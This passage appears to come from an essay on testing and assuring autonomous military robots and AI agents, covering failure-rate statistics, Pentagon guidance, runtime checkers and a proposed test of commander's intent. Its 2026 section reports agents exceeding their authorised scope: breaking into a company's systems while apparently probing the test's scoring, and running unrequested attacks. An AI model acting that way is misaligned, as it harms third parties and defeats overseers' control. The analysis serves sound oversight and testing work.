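Exercises for lieutenants have the same limitation, though armies can assume more about people than about machines. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argued in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers will have to check machines explicitly for failures that armies have so far avoided through human training and common sense. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon.

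### What 299 successes can show

Suppose testers send a robot to find a crossing 299 times, and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. The testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. In general, after n trials without a failure, they can claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

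| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers have to set the number of trials before testing begins. If they can keep adding trials after each failure until the figures look acceptable, they will pass robots that should fail.

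The first row would be enough for the commander in the earlier example, who should delegate once the chance of success is above 80 per cent. He would want something nearer the last row before relying on the robot not to lead the battalion into friendly artillery fire, but nobody can run three million live trials. Sparrow and colleagues noted that testing alone cannot show that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, so the Pentagon already relies on analyses to show this when it fields systems containing explosives.

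The table's figures also hold only if the trials are independent. Testers might reach 299 trials by running 23 scenarios 13 times each. If the robot always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have only 23 separate observations, which rule out only failure rates above about 12 per cent. Agents built on language models do vary from run to run. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain that each step of such an agent's work becomes the input to the next, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. Repeating a scenario shows how widely the agent's behaviour varies there, but testers still need new scenarios.

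Even 299 independent trials support the 1 per cent figure only for conditions like those the testers sampled. Suppose the robot fails 0.2 per cent of the time in conditions they anticipated and 40 per cent of the time in others, which occur on one mission in twenty. Its overall failure rate is then about 2.2 per cent, eleven times what the testers would estimate from the trials, and nine tenths of its failures occur in the unanticipated conditions, the ones for which the commander gave it initiative. If an enemy finds conditions in which the robot always fails and creates them on half its missions, it will fail on at least half, however rare those conditions were in testing.

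Testers cannot try every situation an autonomous agent might meet. If a crossing has twenty features with ten possible values each, there are a hundred billion billion combinations, and a simulator that ran a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of a whole country without asking everyone, because they draw a thousand people roughly at random from a known population. Sparrow and colleagues argued that testers of autonomous systems cannot do the same, since nobody knows how often each combination will occur in a real operation. Small changes in the inputs may also cause large changes in what the system does, so a robot that succeeds in water half a metre deep and one metre deep could still fail at some depth in between.

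### The Pentagon's guidance for testers

In September 2025 the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which gives detailed advice on testing machines that act in the physical world, such as vehicles and drones. The guidebook is not binding, and its compilers expect to revise it often.

Testers of the battalion's robot would start with a specification of its permitted behaviour. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. "Find a suitable crossing" is untestable until somebody defines "suitable", but testers can check whether the robot obeys "Stay inside the battalion's area, and never report a ford as open to trucks without measuring its depth and its bed".

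A specification can still group actions that no commander would confuse. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning agent that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area, and the other removes the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassigning a unit" might test only the first and assume that the second is acceptable.

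Specifying what an agent should do also conflicts with giving it initiative. The guidebook cites a 2023 international declaration, endorsed by 58 states, under which military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested within them. A robot limited to a list of foreseen actions would be no help at a collapsed bridge. Testers can ease the conflict by specifying the purpose and limits while leaving the method open, as a mission order does, but then they have to judge methods they did not expect.

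Simulation and live trials come next. Engineers test each component, such as the camera software, alone and then inside the finished vehicle, where it has to work with everything else. A simulator can present thousands of rivers in a night, but it models them as its programmers imagine them. If the robot failed at 0.5 per cent of simulated crossings and then at 3 of 30 real ones, the simulator would almost certainly have left something out, because if it were accurate, a result that bad would occur in only about one in 2,000 sets of 30 real crossings. Thirty live successes would be much weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, because they would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

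Pentagon policy requires that every simulation be accredited for a specific use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans state when testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it, especially for machines that an enemy will try to deceive.

The guidebook also recommends trials in which an expected human fails to respond. Its example of human intervention is a driverless vehicle that pulls over at roadworks and calls a remote operator. Testers need to find out what happens both when the operator takes over and when nobody answers. Nobody answered the fictional ambulance at the fallen tree, and its designers should have known beforehand what it would do.

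Some failures will get past any trial, so the guidebook includes runtime assurance, meaning safeguards that work while the agent is operating. Richard and colleagues describe versions for software agents in which a separate checker compares each proposed action with written rules and blocks forbidden ones. Engineers can sometimes verify those rules mathematically, but they cannot verify the agent's reasoning this way. If the agent tries to leave its area on one mission in 100, and the checker misses one attempt in 1,000, the agent will get out on one mission in 100,000. The calculation fails if both depend on the same satellite signal, because an enemy who falsifies it will mislead both. A checker also cannot make the agent pursue its mission. A robot sent to find a ford could sit inside its area all night without breaking a rule.

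Testing continues after the army fields the robot. The guidebook criticises the traditional assumption that a system stays the same once delivered, and recommends automated tests of software changes, which may arrive weekly or even daily. It acknowledges that testers will have to choose between speed and thoroughness. Early success in the field offers little reassurance, since a robot that fails on 1 per cent of missions has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 100 without a failure. Reviewing a random sample of missions would catch failures that nobody reports, such as a poor choice of ford that makes the column an hour late.

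A companion to this guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust among the things that need testing. Slides about it from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, say that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Evaluators will therefore have to describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks in conditions they have not tested.

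The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) published its own guidebook in April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an online research note, the guidebook covers lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning and stresses both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, written after the centre opened, reported that there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI. Mezzacappa and colleagues' trouble with their questionnaire suggests that such standards were still not close to being established in 2025.

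### Arguing from tests to a decision

Someone still has to argue that the results justify using the robot. Engineers call the written argument an assurance case. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, another paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines it as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Tate compares current machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

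Tate calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and if the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Testers can easily neglect this last condition. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. One explanation is that the doctors had behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment. A battalion's operators might likewise check every depth reading while testers are watching but stop a week later.

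The people who write an assurance case for the robot might claim that it will not report a ford as open unless a loaded truck can cross, and cite 299 successful trials on three rivers as evidence. They must then explain why those rivers resemble the ones in the area of operations, and a critic who knows that the next river has a soft bed can challenge that step. This makes the case easier to check than a general assurance that the robot "passed its tests". But the people who write it usually want the army to accept the robot, so someone independent should look for flaws in their case.

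Richard and colleagues consider this connecting argument the weakest part of the case for agents that use tools, keep memories and delegate work. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly military documents, and concluded that the practices rest on eight assumptions which such agents weaken. Among them are that repeated trials are independent, and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. They found no support for broad claims about how a whole system will behave, and "this agent will stay within the commander's intent" is about as broad as a claim can be. Narrower ones may be defensible once methods mature:

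- the agent works acceptably in a defined role and set of conditions;
- the steps it takes are acceptable, as well as the result;
- software blocks certain actions before they happen;
- its behaviour varies from run to run by a known amount.

They reached their conclusion by comparing the methods with the properties of agents, and they ran no experiments. They saw only public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, so classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps.

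Testers can check some claims only by examining how the machine reached its decision. If a robot sends trucks into deep water, it may have misread the depth, failed to work out that the trucks would sink, or ranked speed above that danger. Sparrow and colleagues assign these faults to the stages of perception, reasoning and selection, respectively. Only a fault in selection suggests that the robot has the wrong priorities, and engineers who guess which stage failed may repair the wrong part. Sparrow and colleagues therefore wanted instruments that record what happens at each stage, though they acknowledged that this would require new methods and that the stages are not always clearly separate.

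### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026 several advanced AI agents did things nobody had authorised. They were software agents working on computer networks, not ground robots, but the Pentagon wants software agents too. In June it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options.

Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July. In OpenAI's case, agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This is uncomfortable for a commander because it suggests that the agents pursued the measure of success at the expense of the purpose behind it.

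On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests were simulated and some of OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, so the figures do not measure how often the released product would do this. They also do not show that the newer model was more inclined to overstep, because they count completed attacks, and a more capable model would complete more even if both attempted the same number.

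On the same day, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

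The shelved release counts in favour of testing, because the company found the fault before its customers did. It is weaker evidence that testing will find faults nobody thought to look for. Richard and colleagues also cite research in which many leading models broke their constraints when experimenters put them under pressure to achieve a result. Such pressure is normal in military operations. In the same research, newer generations of models were not reliably safer.

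### Shattuck's test for machines

None of these tests measures whether a machine does what its commander would have wanted in a situation the order did not cover. Richard and colleagues found no standard criterion for deciding whether a machine has sensibly changed its priorities or drifted from its assigned goal. Researchers could adapt Shattuck and Woods's simulation to provide such a criterion. The proposal below has no results yet.

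A commander would write one order, with its intent and its bounds of authority, and brief it to several lieutenants. Operators would enter the same order into the robot, and the researchers would record exactly what they entered, because a failure may be the operators' fault. People who have had no contact with the robot's developers would write the situations and keep them secret until the test. As in the original, some situations would make the task impossible and others would make it unexpectedly easy. In some, the right response should be to keep to the plan, so that a robot can't score well by always improvising. In others, the quickest way to succeed should lie outside the bounds, to test for the kind of overstepping seen in 2026.

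Before anyone responds, the commander would record the action he expects, the other actions he would accept and those he would forbid. This deals with Keith Stewart's objection that an intent may allow several courses of action. The commander would also estimate each subordinate's chance of matching, so that researchers could score his trust in both human and machine subordinates. A second commander should answer the same questions, because testers can hardly expect a robot to agree with a commander more often than another commander does.

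The lieutenants and the robot would then face the situations in the same simulator, with the same information. Judges would see only each one's movements, reports and orders, in a common format, so that an officer who dislikes robots could not identify the robot and mark it down. For now, the judges should be people. Richard and colleagues report that in the first expert-marked comparison of automated judges, none did well on every kind of task, and that rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning could change a verdict. Altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the automated judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

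Afterwards the researchers would look for lucky matches, like those of the company commanders who had misread the situation, because machines can match by luck too. In one of Richard and colleagues' invented cases, an agent reorders priorities, and an observer cannot tell from the output whether it has responded to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. With a robot, researchers can restore the starting point, change one fact and run the situation again. If the robot held its position because of enemy tanks across the river, it should behave differently when the tanks are gone. A lieutenant would remember the first run, so researchers would have to ask questions or use different lieutenants.

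The score needs to distinguish harmless mismatches from breaches of the bounds. Suppose the robot matches the intent in 80 per cent of situations and breaches a bound in 5 per cent, while the lieutenants match the intent in 60 per cent and never breach a bound. If a match scores 10 points, a harmless mismatch 0 and a breach −100, the robot averages 3 points per situation and the lieutenants average 6, but an army that compared only the match rates would choose the robot.

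The test would have to be much larger than the original. If lieutenants matched 53 per cent of the time, like Shattuck's company commanders, and the robot matched 70 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 130 independent episodes from the lieutenants and another 130 from the robot to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The robot could easily complete that many, but the human episodes would require dozens of lieutenants, each facing a few situations.

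The proposal still faces the difficulty described at the start of this section, because somebody has to invent the surprises. Researchers can reduce it by having several groups write situations separately, one drawing on accidents, another on events that surprised units in past operations, and a third playing an enemy. They would hide one group's situations from the developers, who could learn from the rest. If the robot did as well on the hidden situations as on the others, that would be some evidence that it can handle problems from a new source. Testers could use each hidden set only once, because developers would tune the next version to it.

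### Widening authority by stages

Commanders usually widen a junior officer's authority gradually, and they could do the same with a robot. At first it might only report depths while a soldier decides. Later it might choose its own route along roads with the radio working, then leave the roads, and eventually choose a crossing while out of contact but inside the battalion's area. Tate points out that fielding a system involves a series of decisions, each needing its own assurance case. The Pentagon's guidebook similarly includes task-by-task certification.

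The harm a mistake could do should determine how much evidence each stage requires. Fourteen clean trials may be enough where an error wastes an hour, but hundreds or thousands may be necessary where it could kill people. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next if the tasks differ, and two hundred good road journeys hardly show that a robot can choose river crossings. The commander can get that evidence safely by letting the robot choose crossings while a soldier checks each one before any truck moves. Lieutenants learn in much the same way when a captain asks what they would do and then gives the order himself.

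A lieutenant who moves to a new battalion has to learn its habits, but nobody suspects that she has forgotten how to read a map. A software update, however, might make a robot lose an ability it already had. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an update has left the robot's failure rate at 0.5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it has raised the rate to 20 per cent. The expected failure rate is then about 2.5 per cent, five times what it was. Thirty trials without a failure would reduce the chance of that increase to less than one in 5,000. But if none of those trials involved mud, testers would learn nothing about damage that appears only in mud.

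Engineers can limit the retesting if they can show which parts the update affected. A new map display probably does not affect the evidence about depth measurement, but retraining the software that interprets the sensors could undermine all of it. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of weapons after such changes, and the guidebook recommends the same for unarmed machines.

An agent's track record may not apply in a new setting, even if its software stays the same. The robot may have learned only about rivers with gravel beds, or it may have to work with an unfamiliar partner. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two AI models each produced unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. This is not a typical rate for teams of agents, because the attacker chose the combination.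 But the experiment shows that a team can be unsafe even if each member has been certified separately.

Some agents also change without an update because they retain information from earlier work. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with its sensor observations, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. After a month its behaviour may have shifted considerably, though its version number is the same and nothing has prompted a retest. One remedy they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of live inputs, and compare its decisions with those of the system in service. A person would have to review any differences, since they might mean that the system in service has learned something useful or that it has gone wrong.

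Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have expiry conditions and a named owner. For the battalion's robot, permission to choose crossings might lapse after a major update, when the robot joins a new unit, or after six months without a review. The robot would then go back to proposing crossings for a soldier to check until it passed new trials. The commander should settle these conditions before an operation begins, because he will have a strong incentive to accept the old record once the column is waiting at the river.
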